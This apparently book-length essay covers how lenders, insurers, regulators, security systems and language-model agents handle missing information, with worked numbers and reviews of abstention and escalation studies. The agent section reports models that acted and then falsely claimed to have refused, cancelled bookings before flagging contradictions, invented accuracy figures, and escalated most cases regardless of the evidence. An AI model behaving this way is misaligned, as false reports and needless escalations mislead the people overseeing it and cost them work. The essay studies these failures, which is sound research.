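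Besides repayment habits, bank transactions can reveal medical treatment, religious donations or union membership. An applicant who badly needs a loan may not feel free to refuse access. Kozodoi and colleagues point out that reject inference also reduces privacy, because the lender has to keep data on people it turned away.

New data can bring new proxies for race or nationality. Regular transfers abroad, for instance, might identify recent immigrants, even if the model has no field for birthplace. People who are paid in cash or have no bank account would still have a gap in their records. And if a utility company reports only missed payments, adding its records can only lower a person's standing.

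### When refusing to share becomes the bad sign

Once some applicants can share their bank data, those who don't may look worse by comparison, for the same reason that silence is suspicious when proof is easy to give. For example, if half of 1,000 applicants have a 4 percent risk and the other half have a 12 percent risk, the average is 8 percent, so the lender approves them all and makes 20,000.

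The lender then invites them to share their bank data, which reveals each person's risk. Eighty percent of the safer applicants and 30 percent of the riskier ones agree. The 450 who decline have an average risk of 10.2 percent, just above the break-even rate. A lender that counts refusal as evidence will turn them all down, including 100 of the safer applicants, who may simply value their privacy. All 450 would have got loans a month earlier, and nothing about them has changed since.

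The lender's new estimate is correct, but the lender doesn't have to act on it. It could promise to keep approving people who decline to share their data at the old average of 8 percent. It would lose 1,000 on those 450 loans and make 24,000 on loans to the 400 safer people who shared their data, for a total profit of 23,000 before the cost of collecting the data. That is 3,000 more than it made when it asked for nothing.

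## Neutral defaults in insurance and lending

A lender uses a neutral default when it keeps assuming the old average risk of 8 percent for people who won't share their bank data. It can decide without a reviewer, another document or a pilot loan. But it has to choose a number, and several reasonable definitions of "neutral" give different numbers for the same person.

### What "neutral" can mean

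Many US insurers use credit records to predict how much a customer will claim. Suppose a car insurer charges drivers the expected cost of their claims, based only on driving experience and credit. It has 800 customers with credit scores.

| | Good credit | Poor credit |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced drivers | 450 people, 800 each | 150 people, 1,200 each |
| New drivers | 50 people, 1,000 each | 150 people, 1,400 each |

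Poor credit adds 400 to the cost of insuring a driver, and inexperience adds 200. A 24-year-old with no credit file has just passed her driving test. Other new drivers without a credit score have cost the insurer an average of 1,100 each.

If neutral means the average for everyone, the insurer adds the average credit surcharge to her premium. Of the 800 customers with scores, 300 have poor credit, so the average surcharge is 150 and she pays 1,150. If neutral means the average for people missing the same data, she pays 1,100.

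The insurer could instead leave credit out and refit the model. New drivers with credit scores cost 1,300 on average, because three-quarters of them have poor credit, so she would pay 1,300. The surcharge for inexperience would double from 200 to 400, since it would include some of the effect of poor credit.

For a customer with no credit score, the insurer could also keep the model, make no adjustment for credit, and base her price on her driving experience. She then pays 1,000 if the insurer's price list starts from good credit and adds a surcharge for poor credit, but 1,400 if it starts from poor credit and gives a discount for good credit. Each customer with a score pays the same under either list.

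| Meaning of "neutral" | Her premium |
|---|---|
| No adjustment, list starts from good credit | 1,000 |
| Average of people with the same gap | 1,100 |
| Average of everyone with a score | 1,150 |
| Credit left out, model refitted | 1,300 |
| No adjustment, list starts from poor credit | 1,400 |

The most accurate price is 1,100, provided the insurer has covered enough people like her. Adding an indicator for missing scores would produce the same price, so the missing score still affects what she pays. Refitting would be accurate if scores were missing at random, because new drivers without a score would then cost as much on average as those with one. In this example, those without a score cost less, so refitting overcharges her by 200.

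The choice of average matters even more when the decision is yes or no. Suppose a lender's applicants default at 8 percent overall, those without a score default at 12 percent, and the lender breaks even at 10 percent. The lender approves all the applicants without a score if it assigns them the overall rate, but refuses them all if it assigns them the rate for applicants without a score.

### The NCOIL model act

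The National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL), an organisation of US state lawmakers, writes model laws that states can adopt. Its *Model Act Regarding Use of Credit Information in Personal Insurance* (2002), which it readopted on 15 November 2025, covers car, home and similar policies.

Under the act, an insurer may take a missing credit history or score into account only if it does one of the following:

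- presents information to the state's insurance regulator that the gap relates to risk, and treats the customer in a way the regulator has approved;
- treats the customer as having neutral credit information, "as defined by the insurer";
- leaves credit out and uses only its other criteria.

The first option puts the burden of proof on the insurer, but the act sets no standard for how strong the proof must be. The second lets the insurer, which collects the premium, decide what "neutral" means. The act's wording doesn't rule out the 1,400 in the example, although a regulator might object to it. The third option doesn't specify whether the insurer should refit its model, so it could produce 1,000, 1,300 or 1,400.

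It is hard to find out where insurers set the neutral level. They have to file their scoring models with the state, but the act treats filings about credit information as trade secrets.

Insurers also have a reason to set the neutral price high. Federal law requires an insurer to notify customers who pay more because of their credit reports. The insurer GEICO compared each new customer's price with the price for a neutral score, and notified only those who would have paid less with the neutral score. The US Supreme Court accepted this comparison in *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), so an insurer that sets a higher neutral price has to notify fewer new customers.

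The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents state regulators, summarises each state's rules in *Use of Credit Reports/Scoring in Underwriting* (2025). According to the summaries, 12 of the first 16 jurisdictions in alphabetical order, from Alabama to Iowa, limit how insurers can use a missing credit history. This suggests that such limits are common, though it isn't a national count. The summaries are only a few lines long, so they may leave out exceptions.

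Some states are stricter than the model act. Illinois requires an insurer that considers a missing credit history to certify that its treatment is actuarially justified, meaning that data on claims and costs support it. Indiana bars insurers from using a missing history to refuse cover or raise rates. Two of the four jurisdictions without a specific limit restrict the use of credit in other ways. Hawaii doesn't let car insurers base their rates on credit ratings. In Idaho, an insurer that uses credit can charge the customer with the worst credit factor at most twice as much as an otherwise identical customer with the best. This cap also limits the harm from a badly chosen neutral level.

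### Who pays for a neutral default

Suppose an insurer's average policy costs it 1,000 a year. The 5 percent of customers without a credit score cost 1,100 each, 10 percent more than average, and the other 95 percent cost about 995. If the insurer charges customers without a score the average of 1,000, everyone else pays about 5 more a year, or 0.5 percent.

That cross-subsidy is small, but it grows with the size of the group and the difference in cost. If 30 percent of customers had no score, the others would pay 4.5 percent more. If 5 percent had no score but they cost 50 percent more than average, the others would pay 2.7 percent more.

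Any price based on a group average makes some members pay for others. Suppose half the people without a score cost 900 to insure and half cost 1,300. If the insurer charges them all 1,100, the safer half pay 200 more than they cost, and at 1,000 they still pay 100 more. A customer with a long, clean record might object to paying anything for someone else's missing history, but that objection is about which people the insurer groups together.

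Under the model act, an insurer that can show the extra 10 percent may ask the regulator to let it charge 1,100, so the act doesn't force insurers to provide this subsidy. Showing it takes a lot of data. If 5 percent of ordinary customers make a claim each year and 5.5 percent of those without a score do, the insurer needs about 15,000 people without a score, each covered for a year, to have a good chance of distinguishing the difference from luck. If that group makes up 5 percent of its customers, it would need about 300,000 customers in total.

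An insurer that covers these people at a neutral price can collect this evidence because it sees every claim they make. Its neutral default also serves as a pilot, which a lender would have to set up and pay for separately.

Adverse selection is a more serious problem for an insurer acting alone. If it charges people without a score the average while its rivals charge them 1,100, they will switch to it. Once they make up 20 percent of its customers, its average cost rises to about 1,016, and customers with scores pay 2.1 percent more than they cost to insure. Some of those customers will then leave for a rival that charges them 995, which raises the average further.

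A law that requires every insurer to treat a missing credit score as neutral makes it harder for one company to attract safer customers by charging people without scores more. But if insurers can define neutral themselves, a company can still set a high neutral premium to send people without scores to its competitors. A state could prevent this by defining neutral itself, for example as the average premium of customers who are alike in everything but credit.

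The model act also creates a smaller risk of adverse selection. Customers can ask for a new price based on their current credit at each annual renewal, but the insurer generally has to recheck their credit only every 36 months. Customers who started without a score can therefore ask for a lower price if their new score is good and say nothing if it is poor. An insurer can avoid this by checking everyone at each renewal, which the act allows.

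Finally, a neutral default could reward people for hiding a bad record. In the example, a new driver with poor credit pays 1,400 but would pay 1,150 if the insurer found no score. She can't easily start again under a new name, as a banned marketplace seller can, but she could try freezing her credit file. According to the NAIC summaries, the freeze laws in Alaska, Colorado, Florida, Georgia, Hawaii and the District of Columbia don't apply to insurers setting rates, so a freeze there wouldn't hide her record. Insurers in those places can treat people with no credit history neutrally without doing the same for people who have frozen their files.

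### What lending rules require

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) guarantees mortgages that private lenders make to veterans. Under its underwriting rule, as in force in July 2026, a poor credit history alone is a basis for refusing a loan, but the absence of a credit history is generally not an adverse factor (eCFR, *Underwriting standards, processing procedures, lender responsibility, and lender certification*).

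The VA gives the benefit of the doubt to people whose credit history is missing because they never borrowed, such as recently discharged veterans who may have had no chance to build one and people who prefer to pay cash. If applicants have instead avoided new debt after a bankruptcy or similar problem, the lender should look for evidence of timely rent and utility payments before approving the loan. The VA expects such approvals to be rare and mostly to involve bankruptcies more than three years old.

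The same rule handles other gaps differently. If an employer declines to estimate whether a borrower's job will continue, the lender doesn't have to press for an estimate and judges from the borrower's employment history instead. But if the lender can't verify income that a borrower claims, it must leave that income out, in effect treating it as zero. This difference makes sense because a borrower could inflate her income if lenders accepted unverified figures, but she doesn't control how her employer fills in a form.

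The US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which guarantees rural mortgages, gives narrower protection. Its handbook chapter *Credit Analysis*, revised in March 2020, bars lenders from denying a loan because the applicant relies on a non-traditional credit history, such as records of rent or phone bills. The applicant still needs records for two accounts if one is a year of verified rent, and for three otherwise. The rule doesn't protect someone who has neither a traditional credit history nor these substitute records.

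It can also put applicants without a credit history at a disadvantage compared with people who have a bad one. If the USDA's automated system doesn't accept a loan, the lender checks whether the applicant has a "validated" score, which requires two accounts on the credit report that were opened at least 12 months ago. Debts in collection and debts that a lender has written off both count. Someone with two written-off credit cards can therefore have a validated score and be considered for an exception to the limits on debt payments, although the underwriter may still refuse the loan because of those debts. An applicant with no credit history can't have a validated score, and so can't get an exception, even with perfect rent and phone records.

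India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), advises lenders not to reject first-time borrowers "just because they have no credit history", but doesn't oblige them to follow this advice. The advice appears in RBI's *Best Practices for CIs* (2025), an annex to a direction issued to lenders and credit bureaus in January 2025. The main text, RBI's *Reserve Bank of India (Credit Information Reporting) Directions, 2025* (2025), requires most lenders to "take into account" the best practices when they write or review their policies, with their boards' approval.

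The press often reported a ban on rejecting first-time borrowers merely for lacking a credit score. Millennium Post's *First-time borrowers not bound by CIBIL score for loans* (2025) opened by saying that banks "cannot deny" them loans merely because they have no score from CIBIL, one of India's four credit bureaus. According to Outlook Money's *Finance Ministry Issues Clarification on CIBIL Score for Borrowers*, the junior finance minister had told parliament only that the RBI "has advised" lenders not to reject applications for this reason. But in December 2025 the same minister used stronger wording, stating in a written reply that the RBI "mandates" this, as Upstox's *No credit history, no loan?* (2025) reports.

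By then the RBI was reorganising its rules. Its October 2025 draft direction for commercial banks kept the sentence as a best practice. The RBI said it was consolidating existing instructions on an "as-is" basis, so the final direction, which it last updated in July 2026, presumably does the same.

The advice also appears in RBI's *Best Practices for Banks/FIs*, an earlier annex that seems to date from 2014. If that date is right, lenders became more cautious despite the advice. Ghosh (2023), in *Customers lacking credit scores suffer as lenders put safety first*, reported that 29 percent of applicants who were new to credit received loans in the June quarters of 2021 and 2022, but only 23 percent did in the June quarter of 2023. Lenders may have refused some applicants for reasons other than their lack of credit history, such as low income.

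The Indian direction also bars credit bureaus from reporting that a lender has refused someone a loan, because other lenders might treat that refusal as a reason for their own. This part is binding and may help first-time borrowers more, since one lender's doubt about a person with no credit history can't become a bad mark on her file.

Regulation B, the US federal rule against discrimination in lending, lets a lender refuse an applicant for having no credit history, as long as the refusal doesn't discriminate by race, sex or another characteristic the rule covers. The sample denial letter described earlier has a box for "No credit file". A lender can check it to give the reason for a refusal, but this disclosure doesn't limit how much the missing history can count against the applicant.

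Regulation B helps some people who lack a credit history of their own. According to the VA rule in the eCFR, if an applicant asks, the lender must consider any available history on accounts in the name of her spouse or former spouse that she can show reflects her own creditworthiness. This could help a divorced woman whose household accounts were all in her husband's name, but not a 24-year-old who has never borrowed or married.

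### Fail-safe defaults in computer security

The computer security principle of "fail-safe defaults" seems to contradict neutral defaults. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) recommended that a system refuse access unless someone has explicitly granted it. If an employee isn't on the list of people who may open the payroll file, the computer won't let them open it.

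But the list is meant to be complete, so a missing name means that nobody has given her permission. The computer can refuse her access to the file while staying neutral on whether she would misuse it. A missing credit score is different, because a credit bureau doesn't decide who will repay, and people who would repay can be missing from its files.

Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for the principle also works poorly in lending. They pointed out that designers make mistakes. In a system that grants access only by explicit permission, a mistake tends to lock out someone who should have access, and that person will soon complain. A mistake in a system that allows everything except what it forbids tends to let in someone who should be kept out, which may go unnoticed.

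Lenders can observe repayment only on the loans they approve, a problem known as selective labels, so mistaken refusals go unnoticed. A refused applicant can complain, but she can't prove that she would have repaid. If the aim is to make mistakes visible, refusing everyone without a credit record is the wrong default.

Fail-safe defaults determine what a system does without permission, not how it should estimate an applicant's risk. A lender could fairly treat a loan as a permission too, and may want a good reason before making one, since nobody is entitled to its money. But that doesn't justify raising an applicant's estimated risk from 12 percent to 25 percent.

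Refusing by default is easiest to defend when a wrong approval could do great harm and someone wrongly refused can quickly get the decision changed. The employee can phone an administrator and have the payroll file open within minutes. The 24-year-old can't get her refusal changed as quickly, because she needs credit to build a credit history.

New software is a harder test because the system has to both decide on a permission and estimate a risk. In a hypothetical company, computers check each program's reputation, based on how long other people have used it without trouble. Thirty of every 1,000 programs with no history are malicious. Running a malicious program costs the company 10,000 on average, and blocking a legitimate one costs 50 in lost time.

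Letting an unknown program run costs 300 on average, while blocking it costs about 49, so the company should block unknown programs even though 97 percent of them are harmless. It should not assume that they are as safe as the average program. Attackers can produce a new file whenever an old one gets a bad reputation, so a missing history is evidence of risk here, much as it is for a new marketplace account. A reasonable neutral estimate of the chance that an unknown program is harmful is 3 percent, the rate among programs with no history.

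The company could also run each unknown program in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can't reach real files. Suppose this costs 5 per program, catches 27 of the 30 malicious ones and raises no false alarms. Of the 973 programs that pass, 3 are malicious, or about 0.3 percent. That is below the 0.5 percent at which blocking and running cost the same, so the company should let the programs that pass run. The average cost falls to 35 per program, compared with 49 for blocking every unknown program.

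The fail-safe default and the neutral estimate are compatible here. The company gives the program no access to real files until it has passed the test, and meanwhile records the program's risk as 3 percent and its status as "unknown".

If the company records the blocked program as malicious and shares that label with others, their computers will block it as well, and a small developer's first release may never build up the history it needs. The developer is in the same position as the 24-year-old whose file stays blank, but the program also has a bad record that isn't based on anything it did.

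## Whether language-model agents notice missing information

A programmer can give a new program the status "unknown" and write a rule for that status, but a language model has to work out from text that something is missing.

Here, an agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a database search, an email account or a payment system. A credit-scoring formula gives one answer per case, but an agent takes a series of steps, and at each one it can ask the user, search for more information, act or stop. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) point out in *Act or Escalate?* that every action therefore contains an implicit decision not to escalate, so an agent that sends a payment has in effect decided that nobody needs to review it first.

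### A search that returns nothing

Suppose a company's agent checks new suppliers before paying them. Of every 1,000 new suppliers, 20 are fraudulent. The agent searches a database for one supplier and gets an empty list.

The database might be a list of firms banned for fraud, which includes 8 of the 20 fraudulent firms. It might instead be the official company register, where the search misses 10 of the fraudulent firms and 49 of the 980 honest ones, often because they trade under another name. Or the connection might have failed, so that every search returns an empty list.

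| Source of the empty list | Suppliers with this result | Fraudulent | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of banned firms | 992 | 12 | 1.2% |
| Company register | 59 | 10 | 16.9% |
| Failed connection | 1,000 | 20 | 2.0% |

If paying a fraudulent supplier costs 10,000 and a review that always catches fraud costs 150, the agent should escalate when the risk of fraud is above 1.5 percent. It should therefore pay in the first case and look further or escalate in the second. In the third, it should run the search again.

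But the list is empty in all three cases, and the agent has to describe it in words. Writing "no adverse records found" makes a failed search look like a clean record, while "supplier could not be verified" makes the 49 honest firms look suspicious. A person or agent reading the summary can't tell what the first agent searched or whether the search worked. The tool's designer can help by having the tool return different messages for "no match" and "search failed".

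### How eight models decide whether to escalate

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested language models on records of human decisions. The models predicted whether a guest would keep a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether raters would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user would prefer. The researchers used a fifth dataset, of dilemmas for self-driving cars, as a secondary check.

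The loan data were 20,000 applications to LendingClub, half of them accepted. An answer counted as correct if it matched the lender's decision, regardless of whether the borrower repaid. A model can therefore do well by copying the lender's habits. In the LendingClub records described earlier, no application without a credit score led to a loan.

Each test had two turns. In the first, the model read a case and usually a hint about accuracy, for example that 91 percent of applicants with a FICO score above 700 were approved. It then made a prediction. In the second turn, it saw its prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate.

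All eight models escalated less often when the hint indicated higher accuracy, but their overall escalation rates were very different. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a line to each model's results to find the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time.

| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
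| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |

A threshold over 100 percent means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate most cases even if its predictions were always right. If an error is four times as bad as an escalation, Chow's rule puts the best threshold at 75 percent. A company that switched from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini would get a much less cautious agent, even with the same instructions. Caution doesn't consistently rise or fall with model size either, since the larger Qwen model is more cautious than the smaller one, but the larger GPT-5 model is less cautious.

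DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the hint and compared the new escalation rate with the earlier ones to estimate the accuracy implied by each model's escalation decisions. Implied accuracy was higher than actual accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case (66 percent). GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an implied accuracy of 80 percent and an actual accuracy of 78 percent. But its implied accuracy was up to 38 points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on toxic comments.

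### Why an invented accuracy figure matters

Telling a model the penalties for errors and for escalating helps most if the model is also allowed to reason. The table shows how often two models made the better choice when the penalty for an error was four times the penalty for escalating.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Plus a statement of the costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
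| Plus more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Plus both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B by training it further on worked examples. Each example showed how to get the error rate from the accuracy given in the hint, multiply it by the relative cost of an error, and escalate if the result was above 1. The model then made the right choice almost 100 percent of the time, even on the film data, which it had not trained on. This is a modest result, because the hint gave the model the accuracy, which is the hard part, and left only arithmetic.

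When they removed the hint, the result fell to about 84 percent on both the hotel and the loan data. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy figure, usually somewhere between 75 and 85 percent. Suppose it makes up 80 percent when the truth is 60:

| Cost of an error relative to escalating | Using the invented 80% | Using the true 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4, act | 0.8, act |
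| 4 | 0.8, act | 1.6, escalate |
| 20 | 4, escalate | 8, escalate |

The invented figure changes the decision only in the middle row, so averaging over many cost ratios hides most of the damage. At a ratio of 4, the model was right only 48 to 68 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for random guessing.

For missing data, this result matters more than the 100 percent. An agent with an empty search result usually has no hint, because nobody has measured how often suppliers with that result turn out to be fraudulent. The company in the example can know the 16.9 percent only if it has followed up on suppliers that weren't in the register. If it has always turned them away, it has the selective labels problem, and the agent may make up a plausible number, with written reasoning that looks as careful as it would with a measured one.

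### Questions that can't be answered as asked

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models notice gaps in ordinary questions. In one example, an owner asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't state the dog's weight. The benchmark combines 20 datasets and has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones to catch models that abstain too readily. Some of the unanswerable questions lack a key fact, and others rest on a false premise or have no known answer. A model counts as abstaining if it declines to answer, expresses uncertainty or asks for clarification.

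The 20 models did well on questions with no known answer but did poorly on most other kinds. On MediQ, a set of medical questions, they almost never abstained when they should have. Larger Llama models did hardly any better than smaller ones.

Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two models trained for step-by-step reasoning with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24 percent less on average. They did worse even in mathematics and science, the subjects this training had targeted. They often invented the missing fact, and sometimes expressed doubt in their reasoning but then gave a definite answer. When one of them was allowed to reason for longer, its accuracy rose, but its ability to abstain stayed the same or got worse. Instructions that described when to abstain helped both kinds of model.

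*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models can internally represent that a problem has no solution and still fail to abstain. This supports the idea that the problem is partly that models fail to express what they have detected. If so, an agent could register that a supplier search was inconclusive and approve the payment anyway.

### Scoring rules that reward guessing

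In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the way developers test models encourages them to guess. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 20 percent chance of being right therefore scores 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" scores 0, so developers can raise a model's score by training it to guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers this way.

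They propose stating a confidence target t in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. With a target of 90 percent, the penalty is 9 points. The 20 percent guess now loses 7 points on average, and guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90 percent sure, which is the threshold Chow's rule gives for these scores.

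A search tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess. If an agent's search finds nothing and the grader accepts only a verdict on the supplier, the agent still scores best by guessing. Kalai and colleagues also note that such grading gives no credit for asking for clarification, which is often what an agent should do.

The argument about incentives is sound, but it doesn't measure how much of the guessing comes from tests and how much from other parts of training. One way to find out is to change the reward. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model for writing "I don't know" and indicates the size of that reward in the prompt.

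### What newer tests have confirmed

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each in a complete and an incomplete form. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for the missing information or declined to answer 33.7 percent of the time when the question was incomplete. When they did answer an incomplete question, they were wrong 52.0 percent of the time, compared with 39.1 percent for complete questions. Only 5.7 percent of the answers to incomplete questions stated an assumption or mentioned the gap, and wrong answers used cautious wording about as often whether the question was complete or incomplete. A reader therefore has little chance of spotting the guesses. The models were told to answer concisely, which may have made them less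 likely to ask.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant test for agents with tools. It contains 263 pairs of tasks, such as booking travel or managing files. The agent should act in one version of each pair, while the other version differs in one detail that should make it refuse or ask. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so one that always acts scores zero.

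The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5 percent of the pairs right. On average, models correctly handled 81 percent of the tasks where they should act but only 59 percent of those where they shouldn't. They got 61 percent of pairs right when tools were missing or broken, but only 40 percent when information was missing, ambiguous or conflicting. When the problem appeared only during the task, 74 percent of the agents that failed had already received the warning sign in a tool's output. Clearer messages from the supplier database would therefore help less than expected.

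Agents also need to report a problem before they act. Given contradictory instructions about a new booking, seven models cancelled the existing flight before they mentioned the contradiction. In 2.6 percent of the runs where an agent should have held back, it acted and then claimed to have refused.

Wilcox, Gao and colleagues tested the newest models in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (October 2026). They gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, each with the option "I abstain from answering." When the right answer was among the options, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, while ChatGPT Astra abstained 63 percent of the time. When they replaced the right answer with a wrong one, abstention rose by only 5 percentage points on average. The increase was statistically clear for just two models, ChatGPT Astra (11.1 points) and Claude Fable 5.1 (10.8).

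An agent can thus abstain often because it is cautious in general, not because it notices that information is missing. An agent that escalates 63 percent of suppliers regardless of what the search returns will catch many bad ones, but it will also send most of the good ones to a reviewer.

These tests support two of the older findings, that models differ widely in how readily they abstain, even within one company's range, and that they often answer when they shouldn't. The evidence on model size and reasoning is older and narrower. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gave models images and instructions for robots, and found that within the GPT-5.4 family, size made little difference and more reasoning effort lowered abstention. This partly retests AbstentionBench, whose main result concerned reasoning training. Wilcox and colleagues ran every model at high reasoning effort, so their test can't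 show what effect reasoning has. The effect of reasoning may also depend on what developers reward, since *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the improvement named in its title. Nobody seems to have repeated the threshold measurements from *Act or Escalate?* on late-2026 models.

### Loan files with blank fields

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *JevRisk*, gave incomplete real loan files to Jev, a language model that reads a case and returns a probability for a yes-or-no question. Of the applicants to Home Credit, a consumer lender, 31 percent had no occupation on file, and the case described it as "not stated". They asked Jev whether the applicant's occupation and income type made repayment trouble likely. The median probability was 0.21 for applicants with no stated occupation and 0.14 for everyone else.

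The model was not trained on these borrowers' outcomes, so it had no evidence from this lender that a blank occupation predicted default. Yang and colleagues concluded that the model's answer reflected the missing field, and they replaced the answer with 0.14, a neutral value taken from the people who had stated an occupation. They did the same for the 6.7 percent of Lending Club loans with no job title. The correction may be incomplete because the final score also depends on a second question, about the applicant's difficulty repaying, which the model answers from the same file, where the occupation is still "not stated".

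*Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness* (2025) found the opposite mistake. When off-the-shelf models predicted risks from clinical records, they failed to pick up what a missing value can reveal about a patient. *RealFin* (2026) removed conditions from finance questions and found that models built for finance guessed less often but still struggled to identify what was missing. An agent with that weakness might escalate a supplier without being able to tell the reviewer what to look for.

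There seems to be no published study of language models deciding benefit claims with blank fields. The closest is *Getting in the Door* (2024), which used GPT-4-turbo to screen applicants for free legal help and ask follow-up questions. A supervising attorney was satisfied with the system overall but often thought it could have asked more.

### When to stop searching and hand over

An agent that notices missing information still has to choose between searching further and escalating. In the supplier example, 59 firms weren't in the register, and 10 of them were fraudulent. Escalating costs 150 per firm. If a second search, by tax number, costs 2 per firm and finds 45 of the 49 honest firms but none of the fraudulent ones, only 14 firms need a reviewer, and the average cost falls from 150 to about 38. So even at a 16.9 percent risk of fraud, the agent should search again before escalating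 if it has a good search left. Once it has no searches left, it should escalate any firm with a risk above 1.5 percent.

Mathematicians call this an optimal stopping problem. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, applies it to a small model that can hand a task to a stronger one partway through an answer. After each token (a word or part of a word), the system updates its estimate of the chance that the finished answer will be right:

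new log-odds = old log-odds + weight of the new evidence

The evidence is, for instance, how uncertain the model was about the next token. Shaikh learns its weight from past answers known to be right or wrong. The system hands over when the estimate falls below a threshold, which at the last step is

chance that the stronger model is right − cost of handing over / cost of an error

This is the earlier rule for a fallible reviewer, with the stronger model as the reviewer. At the last step of Shaikh's simulation, the threshold is 0.9 − 0.15/1 = 0.75. Before that, the threshold balances the penalty for the remaining work, which favours handing over early, against the chance that more evidence will settle the matter, which favours waiting. When each of the 40 steps carries a penalty of 0.002, waiting loses little, so the threshold rises slowly from 0.02 to 0.08 and then jumps to 0.75 at the end.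 When the penalty is 0.02 per step, the threshold stays near 1 for the first 20 steps, drops to about 0.20 and then rises again. Shaikh had earlier claimed that the threshold could only rise over time, but withdrew the claim.

The test on real models was much simpler, using 257 programming tasks and two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder. On their own, the smaller model solved 62.3 percent of the tasks and the larger one solved 80.9 percent. With one fixed threshold, the smaller model handed 37 percent of the tasks to the larger one, on average 29 percent of the way through. Together they solved 74.7 percent and generated slightly fewer tokens than the smaller model alone. That comparison makes the combination look more efficient than it is, because it counts all tokens equally even though the larger model uses more compute per token. The experiment didn't test the changing threshold, and it handed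 tasks to another model instead of a person.

The method also depends on an accurate estimate of success. Shaikh simulated failures that give off the same signals as successes. When these made up 30 percent of the failures, accuracy fell from 95.2 to 85.7 percent, and the share of cases the system handed over fell from 47 to 37 percent because these failures looked like successes. An empty search result could easily produce failures of this kind. Because "No adverse records found" is a common phrase, a model can write it with little uncertainty about the next word even if the database has never covered the supplier's country.

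## How to evaluate an escalation policy

Escalating a case helps only if it leads to a better decision, so an evaluation has to follow each case to its outcome. The lender in the earlier examples earns 100 on a repaid loan and loses 900 on a default. Suppose 1,000 people without a credit score apply, and 880 would repay. The lender can refuse them all, approve them all, or pay 15 per case for a review. Reviewers who get new documents, such as rent records, approve 80 percent of the applicants who would repay and 30 percent of those who would default. Reviewers who only reread the application approve half of each group.

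| Policy | Profit | Repayers refused | Defaulters approved | Decisions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 880 | 0 | 12% |
| Approve everyone | −20,000 | 0 | 120 | 88% |
| Escalate, new documents | 23,000 | 176 | 36 | 79% |
| Escalate, nothing new | −25,000 | 440 | 60 | 50% |

Approving everyone scores highest on accuracy even though it loses 20,000, because accuracy counts a 900 loss and a missed gain of 100 as equal mistakes. The default rate among approved loans is no better a guide, since a lender that refuses everyone has no defaults.

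If reviewers approve a share a of the repayers and a share b of the defaulters, and each review costs c, the lender's profit is

88,000a − 108,000b − 1,000c

With the better reviewers, escalating is more profitable than refusing everyone if a review costs less than 38. If a review costs more than 58, escalating loses more than approving everyone. The reviewers' skill matters just as much as their cost. The other reviewers would lose the lender 10,000 even if they worked for free. Reviewers who approve 70 percent of repayers and 40 percent of defaulters would earn the lender only 3,400 after review costs of 15 per case.

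The ranking also depends on whose costs the evaluator counts. If each wrongly refused repayer loses something worth 25, refusing everyone has a total cost of 22,000, more than the 20,000 lost by approving everyone. (This leaves out the harm that a default does to the borrower.)

### Error rates at every threshold

Researchers usually test an earlier step, in which the model picks the cases it shouldn't answer. They rank cases by the model's confidence and calculate the error rate among answered cases when it answers only the top case, then the top two, and so on. They plot this error rate, called selective risk, against the acceptance rate, the share of cases answered. A smaller area under the resulting curve (AURC) is better, and *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) calls AURC a popular summary metric.

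*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) showed that this area can favour the worse of two models. In this invented example, each model answers ten cases.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, by confidence rank | 1st, 10th | 4th, 5th, 6th |
| Accuracy | 80% | 70% |
| Chance that a right answer ranks above a wrong one | 50% | 43% |
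| Area under the selective risk curve | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Traub and colleagues' area | 0.11 | 0.18 |

Model A is more accurate and ranks its answers better, but it has the larger area under the usual curve because its most confident answer is wrong. That error makes the selective risk 100 percent when A answers one case, 50 percent when it answers two and 33 percent when it answers three. An error in the most confident answer adds 29 times as much to the area as an error in the least confident one.

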